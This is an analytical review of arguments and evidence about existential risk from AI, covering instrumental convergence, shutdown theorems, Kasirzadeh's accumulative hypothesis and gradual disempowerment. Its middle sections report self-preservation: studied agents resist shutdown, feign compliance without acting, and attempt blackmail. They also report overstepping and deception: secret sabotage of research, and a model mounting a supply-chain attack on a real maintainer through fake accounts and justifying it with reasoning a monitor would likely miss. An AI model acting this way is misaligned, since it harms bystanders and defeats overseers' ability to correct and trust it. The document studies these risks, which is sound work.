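The next difficulty is stating the values correctly. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell and Peter Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner that its designers score by the amount of dirt it picks up. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

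Human values are flawed. A superintelligence that was only as friendly towards other forms of life as people are might treat humans rather badly. It could also prevent moral progress by making today's values permanent, and people looking back are usually glad that this did not happen to the values of earlier centuries.

Some of these reasons bear less on extinction than others. Developers don't have to settle every moral disagreement to build a system that avoids killing everyone, because almost everyone agrees that it should. Likewise, the flaws in human values matter most under the broader definitions of existential catastrophe, which include a future that is permanently much worse than it could have been.

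The difficulty of stating values bears more directly on extinction, but it has changed since Vold and Harris wrote. Developers of today's leading models don't usually write a complete objective by hand. They train the models on examples and feedback, and this brings problems of its own. Bales and colleagues describe two:

- **Reward misspecification.** Training accidentally rewards the wrong behaviour. One system learned to play a boat-racing game in which it received rewards for points. Instead of finishing the race, it steered in circles and collected points indefinitely.
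- **Goal misgeneralization.** The reward is right, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations it met in training. Another system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. It went on collecting shields in places that had no monsters, where this was a waste of effort.

The second problem is harder to fix by choosing rewards more carefully, because it can arise even when the rewards are correct. Together, the two problems make it likely that training will leave some systems with goals their developers didn't intend. Wasting time on shields is far less harmful than destroying humanity, but proponents argue that even slightly wrong goals can lead to dangerous methods.

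### Ordinary goals and dangerous methods

Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would have basic drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual candidates are self-preservation, self-improvement, keeping one's current goals and acquiring resources. Omohundro pointed out that every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, and inferred that having more of these helps with almost any goal. Exceptions include the goal of doing nothing.

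Bostrom's paperclip maximizer shows how this could lead to disaster. Suppose a company gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. At first the system makes the factory more efficient, which pleases the owners. Then it finds ways to earn money for more steel and buys computing power to improve its plans. It predicts that the owners will eventually decide they have enough paperclips and switch it off. That would mean fewer paperclips, so it makes sure they can't. One more paperclip is always better by its goal, so it eventually takes the land, metal and energy that people need to live.

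The story assumes that the goal has no upper limit, that the system has no other goals, that taking resources works better than trading for them, and that nobody is strong enough to stop it. Setting an upper limit may not help much. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a system told to make exactly a million paperclips could still use endless resources checking its count, since it could never be completely certain that it had finished.

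The assumption that the system cares about nothing else is easier to challenge. If it also gave moderate weight to obeying the law or leaving people unharmed, every step after the first few would conflict with something it cares about. Developers train today's models towards many such aims at once, so a single unlimited goal describes them poorly. The paperclip maximizer is still a useful toy example because it shows that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

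### Counting outcomes

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved theorems that seem to show how often an agent's goals would lead it to behave dangerously. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the one about shutdown, which applies when shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. For most reward functions, which assign a value to each state, an agent that seeks the highest long-run average reward then does best by avoiding shutdown.

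A small example shows the idea. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others, A, B and C. Its values are unknown, so draw a random number for each of the four outcomes in the same way. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest number, and three of the four require staying on. The chance that staying on is best is therefore:

3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4

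If an agent that stays on can reach *n* outcomes, the chance that staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 in 100 when *n* is 99.

The result doesn't depend on how the numbers are drawn, as long as the method treats all outcomes alike. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18. Shutdown usually loses because it rules out three outcomes and offers only one. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent fears death.

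The incentive to stay on, however, depends on the agent being able to choose among those possibilities. If staying on led to A, B or C purely by chance, it would be worth the average of the three, and if the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown would be better half the time. More capable systems can better steer towards the possibility they prefer, which is one reason to expect the incentive to be stronger in them.

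The "three times in four" figure assumes that an AI's values are drawn at random. Nobody builds an AI that way, so the figure is not a forecast. If training made systems value shutdown on request above every alternative in 99 cases out of 100, they would have a reason to avoid shutdown in only one case in 100, however many outcomes shutdown closed off. If training instead rewarded finishing tasks whatever the consequences, the proportion could be far higher than three in four.

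The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence on the assumption that an AI's desires are random. Bales and colleagues report that he found some of the goals usually considered convergent to be plausibly so, and others not. They add that the assumption of random desires limits his negative results, because real systems will have the desires that their training produces.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies two further gaps between instrumental convergence and existential risk. One comes from applying his point about agents with several goals to shutdown. Staying on might conflict with another of the agent's goals, such as respecting human preferences, so predicting what the agent will do requires an account of how it weighs them.

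The other gap is that a random draw treats the outcomes as unrelated. The superintelligence hypothesis requires an AI that resists shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. But a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an AI might have. An AI that wanted to run a successful airline, for example, would have no passengers left. Proponents therefore have to assume that the AI gives no weight to human welfare or anything else that depends on people, or that some other goal outweighs all of this.

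Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under certain assumptions, it implies that an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers what would happen if they didn't. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad uses his dog to suggest why that might be wrong. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he drops it if asked, even though he would much rather eat it. An agent's preferences can depend on what people have asked it to do. Whether developers can reliably train a very capable AI to have such preferences is a practical question that neither theorem resolves.

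### Models facing shutdown or replacement

Zhang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested 15 models from six developers in 142 simulated scenarios. In each, a simulated human gives an AI agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand over its work to a replacement or give up computing power. The agent can then act through simulated tools. They define self-preservation as anything the agent does to stop, postpone or undo a decision to shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it, whatever its reason. Two AI judges rate the behaviour, and fixed rules check the record of the agent's actions to see whether it took the necessary step.

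Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of the runs. In 70% of those, the human did not get the outcome they needed. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found that stopping for a security update would mean permanent deletion. It wrote that it would keep running in the background, and it never used the shutdown tool. In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

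Twelve of the study's scenarios have eight variants each, and every variant reduces one pressure on the agent, which makes the study a controlled experiment. The severity of the consequences for the agent mattered most. Self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when the human planned to delete the agent, but in 12% when the human planned only to restrict it.

This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since an agent can still achieve something if it is restricted but not if it is deleted. But models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fear death, and the agents might be imitating them. The reasons agents gave suggest that both explanations may play a part. Reducing the severity was the only change that made agents less likely to resist while citing their own fate. Four other changes made them less likely to resist while citing the task. Resistance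 that cites the task fits the thesis better, though Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its actions.

Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are Google models, and the newer one had the lower rate, so self-preservation does not simply increase as models improve. The overall figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to put agents under pressure.

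Some apparent self-preservation may be confusion about instructions. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A clear instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

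A review of two earlier studies, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), is similarly cautious, concluding that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by a scenario's design. Zhang and colleagues' variants partly address this problem because they change one feature of the scenario and keep the rest the same.

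Models also disobey for reasons unrelated to their own survival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on an experiment it had objected to, which would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly sabotaged the work while presenting it as legitimate, and in another 8 it intervened openly. Ten of the eleven other models never secretly sabotaged the work. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

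### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether AI models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a flag. It deliberately gave them internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

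In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target might later install. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) confirms that the attack caused no real-world harm.

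Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", a simulated character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the incident would be little evidence about the model's goals. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access.

On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task. Separately, they gave the model the same information and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

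With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

This is evidence against Chorost's expectation that an AI able to recognise a wrong would avoid it. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, but that did not reliably affect what it did. The evidence is limited because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and the model may not have considered the harm at all while working on the task. Across the models that attacked in these replays, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

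When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. It cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such files. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. They describe their evidence for that cause as fairly indirect, because they lack detailed information about the training.

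They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
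| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

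The goal in the original incident was harmless, since AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve the flag. The danger came from the means, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. This is a small-scale example of the pattern P4 describes. But Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete its task, which differs from having a lasting ambition to gain resources or avoid shutdown. The finding about bad reasons may be more worrying for the future, because Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar incident, since the model's written reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

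### Evidence about more advanced systems

Vold and Harris doubt whether misbehaviour in existing AI is good evidence of how more intelligent systems would behave. Their example is specification gaming, in which a system achieves a high score in a way its designers didn't want, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. Unlike the vacuum cleaner, a superintelligence would know what its owner wants, so any failure that comes from ignorance should disappear as systems improve.

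The 2026 failures were different because Mythos 5 could explain what was wrong with the attack, so a better understanding of human wishes would not by itself have prevented it. Greater ability might even have made things worse. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, and more capable models would presumably overcome some of those. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell after Mythos 5, so ability alone evidently doesn't determine it, even if test awareness explains part of the fall.

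Developers can also remove particular failures. In 2025 tests, Lynch and other researchers found that models from several companies would blackmail a fictional user to avoid shutdown. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, though they keep finding new kinds of misbehaviour in their own searches.

Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. He objects to inferring from this that they would resist even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. No experiment has involved stakes close to that high, and a realistic one would be hard to design. It would also become less informative as models got better at recognising tests, so the best evidence about superintelligence may be especially hard to obtain.

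How far the present evidence applies to future systems depends on what causes the misbehaviour. If agents resist deletion because they imitate fictional characters, different training data might solve the problem. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right that training rewards models for finishing tasks and for believing whatever lets them finish, the problem is likely to last longer, because customers pay for models that finish tasks.

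## Whether the catastrophe would be one event or many: Kasirzadeh's assessment

The control problem argument ends with an AI system, or a group of them acting together, overpowering humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any such system. She posted the paper in January 2024 and revised it in January 2025 for *Philosophical Studies*.

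Kasirzadeh calls the conventional view of existential risk from AI the decisive hypothesis. In this view, the risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence such as the paperclip maximizer, that leads to human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms interact over time and weaken society's ability to withstand shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

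Writers on existential risk often describe a single turning point. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that extinction would "eliminate all possibilities but one" and that there would be no coming back. But a loss can be final without being sudden, as when a language dies out over a century. Ord recognises this elsewhere in the book when he contrasts the "small risk of sudden and precipitous catastrophe" from nuclear weapons with the gradual process of climate change. Kasirzadeh quotes this comparison and says that nobody had applied it to existential risk from AI, though Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen came close in 2022.

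### How small failures become large ones

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. Researchers have used it to study financial shocks and climate tipping points. These researchers trace a disaster through four stages. First, something disturbs the system, such as a software bug in one AI model. Second, the effects spread along existing connections, for instance to other programs that rely on the model's output. Third, the effects cascade, because each program builds on the errors it receives or because the effects return to their source and worsen the original problem. Fourth, if this pushes the system past a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

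Kasirzadeh gives no formula, but a simple one shows why thresholds matter. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. The expected total from one failure is then:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + ... = 1 / (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1

If *r* is 0.5, one failure leads to an average total of 2 failures, including the first. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10, and if it is 0.99, the total is 100. Once *r* reaches 1, the average total has no limit, and a cascade can spread until nothing is left that can fail.

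In these terms, the accumulative hypothesis is that AI harms slowly raise *r*. People might notice little for years, since a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a failure to the average total. Then a shock no bigger than many earlier ones brings down the whole system. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from the size of the shock instead.

Kasirzadeh uses this approach to identify what each hypothesis assumes about the world.

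| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Reach | Every important part of society, through the infrastructure that connects them | Particular clusters of institutions, with disruptions that meet and amplify one another |
| Self-correction | None that works, because each gain in the system's power makes the next one easier | Some at first, but less after each disruption |

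The decisive column is useful even to someone who cares only about superintelligence. Kasirzadeh explicitly assumes that a dangerous system would need access to the world, which Vold and Harris's numbered premises omit. Her version of the assumption is probably too strong, because a superintelligence that released an engineered virus would need access to a laboratory but not to stock markets or parliaments.

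The assumption about self-correction is also open to dispute. Kasirzadeh contrasts a superintelligence with predators, whose numbers fall when prey becomes scarce, and says that nothing comparable would restrain it. This is true of the paperclip maximizer because it has no rivals in Bostrom's story. But people who hope that AI systems will check one another expect a real system to have rivals.

### The perfect storm of 2040

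Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Propaganda adapts to each person's reactions, and so many convincing fakes circulate that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors, and attackers use networks of hijacked devices against power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine. Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, AI profiling exposes some groups to unfair scrutiny, and people censor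 themselves because someone might be watching.

The economy is unstable too. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Plans for a universal basic income have fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one, and AI trading systems make markets prone to sudden crashes.

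Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids across three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications make more mistakes in the turmoil, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

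Parts of the story have a basis in fact. Kasirzadeh cites democratic governments that used spyware against opposition politicians and activists, and a company that investigated whether AI for drug discovery could design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. But these cases show only that such harms can begin. Kasirzadeh stipulates how severe they become, including that 40% of jobs are lost and new ones fail to appear.

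She also assumes that the cyberattack succeeds, without identifying the attacker or explaining how one operation could disable so many grids with different equipment and operators. MISTER requires damage that lasts long enough for societies to break down. A blackout in 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but engineers restored most of the supply within about two days.

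Kasirzadeh's largest assumption comes at the end of her argument, where she writes that "the potential for irreversible collapse is a stark reality" but describes nothing that would make the collapse irreversible. By Sienicki and Sienicki's demanding definition, a collapse is irreversible only if humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, which need not have today's institutions or technology. If survivors took three hundred years to rebuild, with different countries and cruder machines, the collapse would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

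### Would people let it happen?

MISTER also assumes that people fail to stop the harms for about fifteen years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. For example, the European Union's employment protections might help it absorb job losses that would destabilise other places.

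Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes the risks worse. This is slightly unfair, because her diagram of the accumulative pathway includes partial recoveries, and she describes a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. But in her MISTER scenario, no election, strike or law improves the situation.

Resistance might not prevent a catastrophe, however. The Luddites lost, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that labour unrest has tended to delay automation rather than permanently stop it. Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost work or autonomy to AI, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off some of the worst disruption. In the formula, successful reforms would lower *r* but violent conflict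 would raise it, so social conflict makes Kasirzadeh's scenario harder to predict without clearly making it less dangerous.

### Collapse and complexity

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before, but humanity neither died out nor lost the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

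This only partly answers the objection. Tight connections make a catastrophe more likely to become global, but the objection is mainly about whether a global catastrophe would be permanent. COVID-19 is also an awkward example because connections helped the recovery. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence internationally within weeks of identifying it, and companies were supplying vaccines within a year.

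Kasirzadeh could have given a better reply by arguing that earlier recoveries may be a poor guide to a worldwide collapse, which would leave no unaffected region to help the others. When the western Roman Empire fell, Constantinople survived and preserved much ancient learning, which later returned to western Europe. Even so, this argument is far from enough to show that survivors with the world's libraries and scrap metal would never rebuild.

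The second objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many small disruptions, so the hypothesis is of little use for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage, because a model that includes interactions between harms is more realistic and can help people decide what to monitor. She recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

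But a more realistic model isn't necessarily usable. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how the feedback loops interact or which signals would warn of an approaching threshold. Until they do, the accumulative hypothesis rules out very little, because both steadily worsening harms and years of apparent calm followed by a crash would fit it. The decisive hypothesis has a similar weakness, since a well-behaved AI might be safe or might be preparing a treacherous turn.

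### Speed, causes and agency

The contrast between one event and many is less sharp than it seems, because MISTER also ends in a decisive event, a sudden cyberattack that blacks out three continents. Without that attack or some other trigger, the world of 2040 would be miserable, but the catastrophe would not have happened. Decisive scenarios also require a long build-up, in which people connect factories, power stations and armies to the computers that a superintelligence might take over.

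It can even be unclear which part of the process is the catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* considers definitions based on how an event changes the expected value of the future, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose society in 2040 is already so fragile that some shock is almost certain to destroy it. Most of the expected value has then been lost before the blackout, which only makes the loss apparent.

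Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses also combine several distinctions that other writers have separated in different ways. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish the two by speed, since decisive risks "trigger all at once" and accumulative ones build up slowly. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh says decisive risks come from agents with central control over the means of destruction, and her example is nuclear war. But Kasirzadeh uses the steady build-up of nuclear weapons as an analogy for accumulative risk. Both uses are reasonable, because the weapons accumulate over decades and a few leaders can launch them in minutes.

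Speed, the number of causes and the role of AI agency can vary independently. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. That catastrophe would build up over a long time but still involve AI systems escaping control. Rival military systems, by contrast, might escalate a border incident into nuclear war within an hour without any of them seeking power. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify even by the number of causes, because about 700 agents worked together but ran on only a few models.

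Researchers have begun to separate these features. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates gradual loss of control on several independent scales, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it involves one agent or many. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps the terms "decisive" and "accumulative" but uses both for systemic risks, and discusses the treacherous turn separately under misalignment. Separating the features is clearer than Kasirzadeh's division because the choice of safeguard depends on which feature is present. Shutting down a system helps only if a particular system is dangerous, while a slow process leaves time to learn from mistakes whatever its cause.

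### Possibility and likelihood

MISTER is a thought experiment, so at best it shows that an accumulative catastrophe is possible. Kasirzadeh goes further, writing that nothing inherent makes her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but this doesn't show that the two are equally plausible. Comparing them would require estimates of both risks, and Kasirzadeh says researchers still need new methods to work out how smaller risks combine.

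The wealth figures and rival currencies make MISTER more convincing, but they also make the exact story less likely, because each detail is another thing that has to happen. The hypothesis does not depend on this story, though, since other combinations of harms might also cause a collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which extends the idea to harms that build up through repeated conversations with AI, describes its own scenario as an illustration rather than evidence.

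The hypothesis is also easy to apply too broadly. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to argue that AI safety researchers should study jobs and inequality, because declining shared prosperity could have cascading effects that end in catastrophe. That is possible, but similar reasoning could make almost any serious social problem count as an existential risk, and a loss of shared prosperity matters even if civilisation survives it.

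### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They treat existing and near-term AI as an existential risk factor, Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

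Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways AI could have a similar effect. An AI arms race between nuclear powers could make a first strike more likely. Recommendation algorithms that spread misinformation could lead people to refuse vaccines during a deadly pandemic. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

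In most of these cases, a nuclear war or a pandemic does the final damage, so Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't have to show that AI harms alone would add up to permanent collapse. MISTER arguably fits this description too, since wars do some of the worst damage in its final stage. However, existing doubts about whether a nuclear war could end humanity also apply to the argument. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave aside most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so they don't establish that its overall effect is harmful.

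They add that an arms race could tempt developers to neglect safety when building a future general AI. Harms from today's AI could therefore make a superintelligence catastrophe more likely, and evidence for the accumulative hypothesis isn't evidence against the decisive one.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. They think this dependence may matter more than voting and consumer choice. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order.

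If AI could do nearly all of this work better than people, that dependence would end. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they can pay less attention to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits and had automated security forces would need its citizens even less. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each one did exactly what its owner asked.

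Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder form, people might be rich, living on investments or government payments, but have little influence over the economy or the state. In the extreme form, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even while the economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues think the extreme form could plausibly end in human extinction.

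Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another could move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, this would create a political problem, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and public opinion that might restrain them.

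Unlike MISTER, this argument includes a reason why the loss might be permanent. After an ordinary collapse, people can rebuild because their work is still valuable. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, a strike would be no threat because nobody would need the strikers, and a revolt would have to defeat automated security forces. The scenario also assumes much more capable AI than MISTER does, which brings it closer to the superintelligence hypothesis, although the way people lose control is less similar.

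The weak point is the claim that institutions keep serving people because they depend on them. Norway has large oil revenues and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Citizens elsewhere might secure legal rights and a share of AI profits while they still have bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition between countries would erode these protections. That could happen, but nobody has yet observed an economy that doesn't need people.

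Research on how people use AI today provides only indirect evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, suggests that if people working with AI produced work that no longer reflected human values but still outcompeted people working alone, economically important work could drift away from those values. The study treats the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than the disempowerment it examines. A whole society might not be able to stop relying too heavily on AI, even though one person usually can.

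### Financial crises and precaution

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to the question of how humanity might survive. Cappelen and colleagues describe four possibilities in *AI Survival Stories*: technical limits might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban its development, powerful AI might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Vredenburgh objects that technical limits would not guarantee safety if the risk is accumulative, because many modest AI systems embedded in governments, armies and businesses could still make society fragile.

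Vredenburgh's main example is a financial crisis, which no single bank sets out to cause. Banks hold less and less cash in reserve, and for years nothing goes badly wrong because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. The loans hide the growing weakness, so nobody demands stricter rules until it is too late. Accumulating AI risks may likewise give no warning in time. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the hope that an AI accident would frighten people into banning dangerous development, which depends on such a warning.

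They are also a problem for the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that decision-makers should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. If 1,000 separate decisions to deploy AI each carry a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, each decision would probably be acceptable under the principle, but together they carry a chance of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh notes that decisive risks can add up in the same way if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

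Cappelen and colleagues reply that their framework already covers accumulative risk because it considers very long periods. If modest AI systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, they would by definition have been powerful enough to do so, and no technical limit would have kept humanity safe. This makes the framework consistent but less useful, because people might have to wait centuries to find out whether such a limit had protected them.

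Their reply about precaution is better. Deploying AI this year makes it harder to stop next year because society comes to depend on it. A careful decision-maker would count that as part of the risk. The total risk would also exceed an acceptable level at some point, even if nobody could tell exactly when. They agree with Vredenburgh that politicians would probably find this difficult in practice.

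### Central control and distributed monitoring

Kasirzadeh proposes different kinds of oversight for the two pathways. To prevent a sudden catastrophe, she recommends central control similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulating harms, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two in a single framework.

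Part of Kasirzadeh's aim is to bring together specialists in catastrophic risk and specialists in social harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The two groups rarely work together, so dangerous interactions between the risks they study may go unnoticed. She calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". She wants researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms build into larger threats as to the failures of a superintelligence.

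The difference in speed supports her division, since a regulator that reports annually could do little about an attack that unfolds in a week. But each pathway needs some of both kinds of oversight. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different people at OpenAI saw warning signs but failed to put them together. Shared monitoring might have helped. Conversely, a network of sector regulators might find a dangerous weakness that none of them has the authority to fix.

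If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a state that takes on more power to protect people from AI may also become harder for those people to control. They recommend measuring the loss of human influence, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening human control over important institutions. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Distributed monitoring requires something to measure. Central banks use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. They can do this because a bank's capital is recorded in its accounts. Public trust and a government's ability to cope with several crises at once are much harder to measure, and Vredenburgh accepts that researchers have more work to do before they can test whole societies this way.

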